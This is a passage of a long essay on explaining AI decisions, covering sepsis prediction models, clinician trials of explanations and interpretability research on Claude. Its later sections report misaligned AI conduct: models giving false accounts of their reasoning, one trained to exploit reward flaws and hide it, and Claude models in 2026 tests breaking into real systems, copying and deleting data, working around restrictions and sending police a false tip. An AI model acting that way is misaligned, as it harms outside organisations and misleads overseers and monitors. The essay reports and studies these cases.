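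Duke registered a trial with deaths as a secondary outcome, and BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists it as completed in July 2019 with 32,003 participants. It too was a before-and-after comparison. The team had considered a randomised design, but it had trained a small group of nurses intensively and feared that they would apply what they had learned to the comparison patients. A later account, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, presents a figure of 62% for prompt antibiotics as a sign of improvement, although the figure describes care before the launch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's predictions in another health system's emergency departments, but did not assess whether patients there survived more often.

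Other hospitals have somewhat better evidence for similar systems. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, another before-and-after study, reports that deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a different neural network. Researchers at Johns Hopkins linked a system called TREWS to 18% lower mortality, according to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. They compared patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts went unconfirmed for longer, so the difference may partly reflect how busy the staff were or how obvious the illness was.

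TREWS lists reasons beside each warning, and clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts. The reasons may not explain why clinicians paid attention, because TREWS also produced far fewer false alarms than earlier systems, and nobody has tested it both with and without the reasons.

### Epic's model and the need for local tests

Most hospitals cannot spend 8,000 hours on a model, so they buy one instead. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays. They found that a patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a patient without it, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

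That model was a regularised logistic regression, the same general form as the bank's loan formula. People could have read it if Epic had published it. Disclosure might have helped, because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results. But to find out how many cases the model missed, a hospital would still have needed to count them.

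Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret. Epic can also adjust it to each hospital's past patients. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, with thresholds set so that each model caught 60% of the cases in the analysis.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
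| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The less readable model did better at every site, but Epic also changed how it built the model and tuned it locally, so this doesn't show that readability was the obstacle. The results also somewhat overstate the second version's performance. The researchers had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no usable score that early. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of the total.

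The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A nurse who saw a score of 25 would have to call the doctor in Michigan but not at Emory. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own validation. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

### Is a reliable model enough?

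The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that a system's accuracy should matter more in medicine than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led them to use treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful testing protects patients better than an explanation that sounds right.

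Durán and Formanek (2018) make a more general argument in *Grounds for trust*, the computational reliabilism that Doboszewski and Elder applied to images of black holes. They argue that people could hardly ever rely on computers if they had to check every step of a large computation before believing the result, since nobody can do that. They look instead for evidence that the process is reliable, which can come from four sources: testing the program and its results, checking whether the results hold up when assumptions change, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) apply this view to medical AI, but they add that a justified belief in an output doesn't settle what a doctor ought to do for the patient.

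Sepsis Watch does fairly well by this standard. Its developers tested it on later patients, and experts chose its inputs and reviewed 50 high-risk cases before launch. Epic's first model does badly because many hospitals relied on it without testing it themselves. A hospital that justifies using a black box by its reliability therefore still needs to scrutinise it and have evidence that it is reliable, which many hospitals lacked.

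Sendak and colleagues also compare Sepsis Watch with laboratory tests. Doctors usually know how often a blood test is wrong, but not how the laboratory produces the result, and they trust it because regulators check laboratories. The comparison is weaker for Sepsis Watch, which largely lacked that safeguard because the Duke team worked with regulatory officials to make sure it counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. The hospital's own committee and safety board had to fill that role. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared the Johns Hopkins system, according to 24x7's *FDA approves AI early warning system*.

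It is also hard to say whether a model or a doctor is more reliable, because the answer can change with the group of patients, as Hatherley (2025) points out in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. For example, a model might be right for 90% of patients overall and doctors for 85%, while among patients on dialysis the model is right for 70% and doctors for 80%. A doctor who disagrees with the model about an elderly dialysis patient has to decide which comparison applies, and there may be no figures for that group. The doctor also can't ask the network for its reasons, as they could ask a colleague.

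Hatherley is also concerned about updates to models. Changes in patients, equipment and record-keeping can make a model less accurate over time, so developers retrain it. The updated model may give a different answer for a patient exactly like one it assessed a month earlier. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to understand how or why an update changed a model. Doctors learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. In experiments that Hatherley cites, the joint performance of people and models dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as people adjusted.

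A warning system that works is especially hard to retrain. If a nurse's call leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the record looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on such records could stop flagging the patients who benefited most from its warnings. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future research.

Developers could report performance after each update, show users how the old and new versions differ on a case, or avoid updates that introduce errors on cases the old version got right. Hatherley thinks each remedy has significant limits. Repeated testing addresses most of the danger if a hospital tests every update on its own patients, but a single validation study provides little evidence about a version released two years later.

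### Human reasons and machine reasons

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that it would be a double standard for critics to demand a complete account of an algorithm's mechanism when we don't demand one from people. Doctors cannot report what their neurons did, and the reasons they give may not match the process that led to their judgement, but we accept those reasons anyway. Disagreements among sepsis specialists support this argument, since two experts who reach opposite diagnoses from the same record cannot both be reasoning reliably.

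The comparison with human judgement answers people who demand to see every parameter, but not those who want the kind of reason a doctor gives. A patient can ask a doctor what would change the diagnosis, mention a fact the doctor missed, and complain to someone if the answer is bad. Sepsis Watch provides this only because a nurse and a doctor stand between the network and the patient. If a hospital removed them to save time, the comparison would no longer support using the network.

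*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) uses the same comparison to defend post-hoc explanations against critics such as Rudin, who object that these only approximate what a model did. Hatherley and colleagues answer that an approximation can still help a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs. They also propose combining such explanations with information about who designed the system, how it was tested and where it fails. They see the black box problem as several problems that need different remedies, and claim only that post-hoc explanations help with some of them.

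This defence is reasonable, but it makes the value of an explanation depend on what people do with it. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which explanations made people rely too much on a model, and others in which people reported similar trust whether an explanation was real or empty.

### Do explanations protect clinicians from a bad model?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised test of this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients they also saw a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of these predictions, for example by making the model predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants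 also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For a biased model, the highlighted parts could be irrelevant, such as bone when the model was responding to age.

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far each version changed this, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
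|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations did not reliably keep the biased model from misleading clinicians. The improvement of about two points could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a gain of seven points. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that such models could be biased, so better training might have helped them interpret the pictures. They also judged written cases online, where they could not examine a patient or consult a colleague.

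In a later experiment, whose results Hatherley and colleagues rely on, Senoner and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw highlighted images than when they saw only the model's predictions. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The tasks may explain why these results differ from Jabbour's. A radiologist can see whether a highlighted patch contains a lesion, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to infer from highlighted bone that the model was using age as a shortcut. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested 220 physicians on chest X-rays and found that highlighting the relevant area improved their diagnoses when the AI's advice was correct but didn't protect them when it was wrong. It also made them quicker to trust the advice, whether or not it was correct.

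Together, these trials suggest that an explanation helps most when clinicians can check it against something they already know how to judge. The Duke nurses' calls allowed this, since a doctor can confirm a fever, but no trial has compared such calls with highlighted images.

### What 36 citizens preferred

Most of these arguments come from engineers, doctors and philosophers. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report the views of members of the public. In 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each met for five days in Coventry and Manchester. They heard from expert witnesses and discussed four situations, two in health care (diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients) and two outside it (shortlisting job applicants and choosing which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme). For each, the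 jurors weighed three imaginary systems, ranging from a less accurate one that fully explained its decisions to a highly accurate one that gave no explanation.

The jurors generally favoured accuracy in health care, but considered an explanation at least as important in hiring and criminal justice. They weighed the harm a wrong decision could do and whether an explanation would help someone challenge unfair treatment or do better next time. A stroke patient, for example, needs the right treatment within hours and can do little with an explanation in that time.

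Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country, and they were choosing between systems whose accuracy the organisers had fixed in advance. Hospitals that bought Epic's first model had no such assurance about its accuracy. Rudin would also dispute the assumption that an explainable system must be less accurate, at least for records that fit into a table. But the jurors' preferences are evidence against applying a single rule to all automated decisions. They would probably have accepted an unexplained sepsis alert if shown that it saved lives, and they might still have wanted Amsterdam's welfare department to give reasons for its decisions.

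## How Claude adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Anyone can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which a doctor cannot do with Sepsis Watch, but the model's fluent reply may be wrong. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, compared one such reply with what they could observe inside the model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version from October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95, but then described a method that it does not appear to have used.

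*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this exchange, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Both papers are in mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to identify the internal parts of a neural network and the computation they carry out. Addition is a convenient test because readers already know the right answer and the usual way of getting it.

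### Features and attribution graphs

Claude handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts one token at a time. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text. Other layers, made up of artificial neurons, process the information at each position. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number, its activation. Researchers had found neurons hard to interpret because many respond to several apparently unrelated things.

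Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the neuron layers with different units, which they call features. Training minimised, in simplified form,

(difference between the imitation's output and the original's) + λ × (amount of feature activity).

The penalty on activity keeps most features inactive at any moment, so each tends to have a narrower meaning. The imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but for arithmetic they could be more precise. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as a grid of dots.

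An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features led to one output token for one prompt. An arrow from one feature to another has the strength

activation of the first feature × weight of its connection to the second.

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, much as the weighted terms add up in the bank's loan formula. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers delete the parts that have little influence on the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. They then manually group features with similar roles.

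### Near 92 and ending in 5

The graph for 36 + 59 contains parallel paths, one of which estimates the size of the sum. Features that respond to numbers of roughly these sizes activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.

Another path determines the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which then activates features for sums ending in 5. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers.

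When the two paths combine, each makes certain outputs more likely, and 95 gets support from both. A rough estimate of 92 is enough to pick out the right number ending in 5, because 95 is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. The model doesn't literally compare these distances.

The model needs the lookup step because a feature responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, which cannot recognise a total directly. Let f(a, b) be the input that a feature receives for the problem a + b. Since one part of it depends only on a and the rest only on b,

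f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature that recognised every sum of 5 would need a positive input for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Because each number contributes separately to the input, the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would add up to the same total as those two. At least one of them would therefore be positive, and the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

This account describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they reversed the activation of the features for the number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Claude confidently answered 98. That answer has the right tens digit, but its last digit is the one 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers. Reversing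 the size features weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In one example, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count from 1959, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence than the original sum, because an explanation fitted only to 36 + 59 would probably have failed on a list of citations.

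### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even these examples "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model".

The imitation is also imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an imitation of a smaller model on its own, it predicted the same next token as the original for only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the two match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies here, because an imitation can reach the right output for the wrong reason. The researchers answered that objection with experiments on the original model, but only for the steps they tested.

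The method takes the behaviour of the attention layers as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it.

The analysis also takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), whereas newer models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

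### Carrying the one

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The graph shows no carrying. The researchers also traced how Claude produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the schoolbook method.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add as training adjusted its parameters to improve its predictions. Nothing in this process forces the explanation to match the method. The graphs also give no evidence that Claude could have described its real method and chose to hide it.

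Claude's reply is false as a technical explanation, but it is a good justification of the answer. Anyone can follow the steps it gives and confirm that 36 + 59 is 95, and a pupil would learn more from them than from the attribution graph. MYCIN's trace, by contrast, was accurate but could not justify the tetracycline rule.

False accounts are more dangerous when the answer is also unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and multiply it by 5. In one version, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In another, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude then gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph indicates that it worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's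 written steps changed to match.

On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, Claude did the calculation it described and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. A reader could not have told this working from the invented working by checking the logic, because 5 × 0.8 is 4.

### How often models mention what swayed them

To measure how common this is, researchers add a misleading hint to a question, pick out the answers it influenced, and check whether the model mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports such a test on open-weight reasoning models, which have public parameters and write out their thinking before they answer. The table covers 10,506 answers influenced by a hint.

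| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in the thinking about 88% of the time and in the answer only about 33% of the time, so someone who sees only the answer misses most of the mentions. But 88% probably overstates how often the thinking disclosed the hint's influence, because the study looked for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

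*Lie to Me* (2026) found that some families of models acknowledged hints far more often than others, but every family acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. This is worrying for everyday use, since people often tell a model what they think the answer is, as the user with the cosine problem did.

A planted hint is also easier to name than many real influences on an answer, so the results don't show how often a model's thinking would reveal, for example, that an applicant's address had counted against them. A developer who asks a model why it misbehaved likewise can't be sure that its explanation includes the real cause.

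### Two things engineers say

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why that mathematics results in the behaviour they see. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* states more bluntly that "nobody understands how large language models work".

The first statement is true of the arithmetic. With the parameters and the prompt, an engineer could write out every multiplication and addition the model used to get from 36 and 59 to 95, and someone else could repeat them. But the list would have billions of entries, and it wouldn't show which operations estimated the size of the sum and which dealt with the last digit.

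The second statement is true at the level of steps a person could follow, which is the level of Marr's question about how a system does what it does. It is no longer entirely true of 36 + 59, because the researchers have identified and tested several of the steps. Anthropic acknowledges that it is still true of most of what models do.

Either statement can mislead an official who hears it alone. The official may take "We know exactly what it computes" as a promise to explain a decision, or "We do not know how it works" as an admission that nobody can log, repeat or test the system, although developers can do all three.

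### How far can people read single neurons?

In 2026 several researchers argued that the imitation network might be unnecessary. The case for using one rested largely on superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that a single neuron helps represent unrelated concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced computations through the neurons themselves and found that neurons gave as sparse a description as learned features.

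In October Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

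Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures are one idea that has branched out. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90% a rough number. That figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similarly hopeful view by a different method. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or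 less. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could still add unrelated concepts at different times.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. When Tigges and colleagues disabled the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. A second model could use a short description of a neuron to judge with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make it fire, but the passages that didn't make it fire were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

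The critics mostly question how far these results extend. The research group inneratom-ai tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed 21.5% of its neurons for each token and the smallest needed 37.9%. But because the largest model has far more neurons, it needed about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 in the smallest. The blogger testingthewaters asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) which texts Goodfire used, and argues that a good explanation should predict what a model does with unfamiliar inputs, such as gibberish or malicious prompts.

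Even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, people may still lack a short explanation of an answer. Someone reading one description per second would need more than three days to get through the 286,000 neurons for a single token. Software can rank the neurons by influence, but an explanation that a person can use will have to leave most of them out. The 90% figure also needs an outside test, which inneratom-ai says it plans to carry out.

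### What an applicant could do with each account

Suppose the bank had a language model assess the loan application, and the model wrote that it recommended refusing it because of the missed payment. The applicant could in principle get three kinds of account.

| Account | What it contains for 36 + 59 | What an affected person could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation | Billions of calculations that end in 95 | Have an expert confirm that the system produced this output |
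| Attribution graph | The sum is near 92 and ends in 5 | Have an expert test whether a suspected factor changed the output |
| The model's own account | Add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens | Check the stated facts and dispute the stated reasons |

The model's own explanation is the least reliable evidence of how it made the decision, but it is the only evidence the applicant can use without help. If a clerk booked the payment to the wrong account, the applicant can prove it and so refute the stated reason, whatever happened inside the network. But if the model actually reacted to the applicant's address, the applicant has no reason to bring that up.

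A loan officer who has checked the model's stated reasons could adopt and defend them as the bank's own. They would then be a justification that a person answers for, but the officer should not present them as a record of what drove the model's output. An American lender would take a risk by copying its principal reasons for refusing a loan from the model's text.

### What auditors and courts might gain

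An auditor who changes one input at a time may miss a factor that the model infers from several facts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

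A model that assesses loans might likewise infer an applicant's ethnic origin from a name, an address and a school. An auditor who could find and suppress the features that represent ethnic origin could test whether the inference affected the decision. A court may need to know whether the model used an inferred trait, but counting outcomes by group, as Amsterdam did, only reveals a disparity.

Auditors may also need to find behaviour that a model does not disclose. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. A feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. One behaviour the model had learned was adding a verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing that feature and related ones cut the probability of such a verse from about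 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew what the model had learned, which an auditor normally would not.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appear to hide it instead. A regulator might need this kind of evidence, because a company whose model no longer answered the test questions could honestly claim to have removed the knowledge.

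Outsiders can do some of this work. With *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. To trace a model whose parameters are secret, an auditor would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

A court should give more weight to a positive finding than to a clean result. If an expert suppresses a feature and the original model's decision changes, the other side has specific evidence to answer. A clean result is weaker evidence because Lindsey and colleagues think there is "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model uses a forbidden trait, and an audit would detect such use a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit would lower the chance only to about 16%.

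Interpretability methods can also produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper calls for researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. A judge could reasonably ask an expert witness to run the same analysis on a random network and show that it does not produce an equally convincing explanation.

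## The 2026 incidents with Claude models: the developer's account and the outsiders' questions

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests and that one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company tried to explain the break-ins by reading the models' reasoning, rerunning the models and examining their internal activity. The police complained that nobody had told them about the tip for months.

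### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic describes four break-ins in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. Each happened during a security exercise in which a model had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional company's computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the mistake resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and nobody intervened.

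Anthropic considers the incident with Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied its users' data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system and stopped after identifying it as real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

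Anthropic found the first three incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began a review two days later, stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and published its first report on 30 July. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, and the fourth incident was found in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

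### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

The first report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet around them was simulated, and Anthropic took this to be what they believed. In September the company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". A model's written reasoning can be an inaccurate account of what drives its behavior, just as Claude's explanation that it carried the one did not accurately describe how it added 36 and 59.

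To test the story about the simulation, Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was using and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called only 1% real. It attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. The comparison slightly favours the copies, because the researchers asked them directly whether each output was real. But even among the outputs that the original model did classify, it called fewer than 2% real.

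The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. Adding a line that explicitly said the target was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

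Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and "recklessness", continuing with a task even when this could cause harm. Its tools for reading the models' internal activity supported these conclusions only weakly. The company says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. The edited transcripts seem to be better evidence, since they show what a model does when its situation changes and don't rely on its account of itself. Their weakness is that the model was continuing from a transcript that already contained some of its bad behaviour.

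### A choice about training

Anthropic found no single cause of the "biased reasoning", but it did find a decision that it regrets. While training Mythos 5, it had early versions of deliberately impossible exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The developers had weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, so they trained one version of the model with them and one without. Anthropic released the version trained without them, which did slightly worse in alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and which employees found much more usable.

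It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained on more of these exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The experiment used only 12 simulated scenarios, so the numbers are rough.

Someone who understood every parameter in Mythos 5 could not tell from them that people had chosen between two versions and preferred the more convenient one. This is the same kind of fact as who set the bank's loan threshold. Outsiders know about the choice because Anthropic told them, and they can now argue about whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

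Anthropic also changed how it tests and supervises its models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, wider checks of transcripts, and stricter requirements for outside evaluators. One of Anthropic's existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

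In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to say how they would behave on the real internet.

### The tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes incidents that the company considers much less severe. For example, Claude models submitted forms on real websites when they should not have, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it identified had "minimal real-world impact".

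One of the incidents took place on 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form as if it might know something about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

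Anthropic explains most of the October incidents as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. This doesn't obviously fit the tip, since a model told to make up tasks on random pages could fill in a form without getting around anything. The task itself seems to explain the tip better. According to a summary of the report posted on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating clearly what the models could do and which sites they could use. Anthropic adds that it can't rely on clear instructions alone, because people give models vague tasks every day.

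CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police learned of the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the department's anger, and The Business Times quotes the police as calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026).

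Anthropic can point out that the tip did no known harm and that the company reported the matter itself. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents*, reports that the company found the October cases during a review that began in July, and a search of that size takes time. But the police still had reason to object, because their site's spam filter, not an Anthropic safeguard, stopped the tip. If the filter had let it through, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead or questioned a victim's family about it, and nobody would have told them to stop.

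The remedy for the delay depends on when Anthropic discovered the tip. If it did so only in October, its monitoring was slow, but if it did so in August, someone decided to wait. Neither problem has much to do with the difficulty of understanding neural networks. To warn the police, Anthropic needed the text of the tip, the date and the name of the website, all of which it could have sent before anyone knew why the model had filled in the form.

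### What a perfect account of the model would answer

The table shows which of the outsiders' questions would be settled if researchers could describe, in terms anyone could follow, everything that happened inside a Claude model during these incidents.

| Question | Would it answer this? | Where else the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model send the tip, or keep attacking? | Yes | |
| Did it represent the systems as real? | Yes, mostly | What counts as a belief is partly a question for philosophers |
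| Would it do the same again? | Partly | The safeguards, and the tasks people give it |
| Why could it reach live websites? | No | The records of Anthropic and its contractor |
| What harm did it do? | No | The organisations affected |
| Who at the company knew, and when? | No | Messages, logs and witnesses |
| Who had to be told, and how soon? | No | Laws, contracts and company policy |
| Who decides what happens next? | No | Courts, regulators and the company's board |

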